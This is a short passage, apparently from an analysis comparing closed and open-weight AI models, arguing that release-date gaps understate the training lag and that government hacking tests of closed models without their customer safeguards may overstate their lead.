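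Comparing release dates can also understate the lag. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Open-weight developers also take time to release a model after training it, so the error is the difference between the two delays. If a closed developer waits 114 days and an open-weight one waits 30, the lag between release dates is 84 days shorter than the lag between the dates training ended.

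Closed models' lead in hacking may be smaller for ordinary customers than in government tests. CAISI and AISI measured the American closed models' capabilities without the system-level safeguards that customers face, while Kimi K3 attempted the exploit tasks with its normal safeguards in place.
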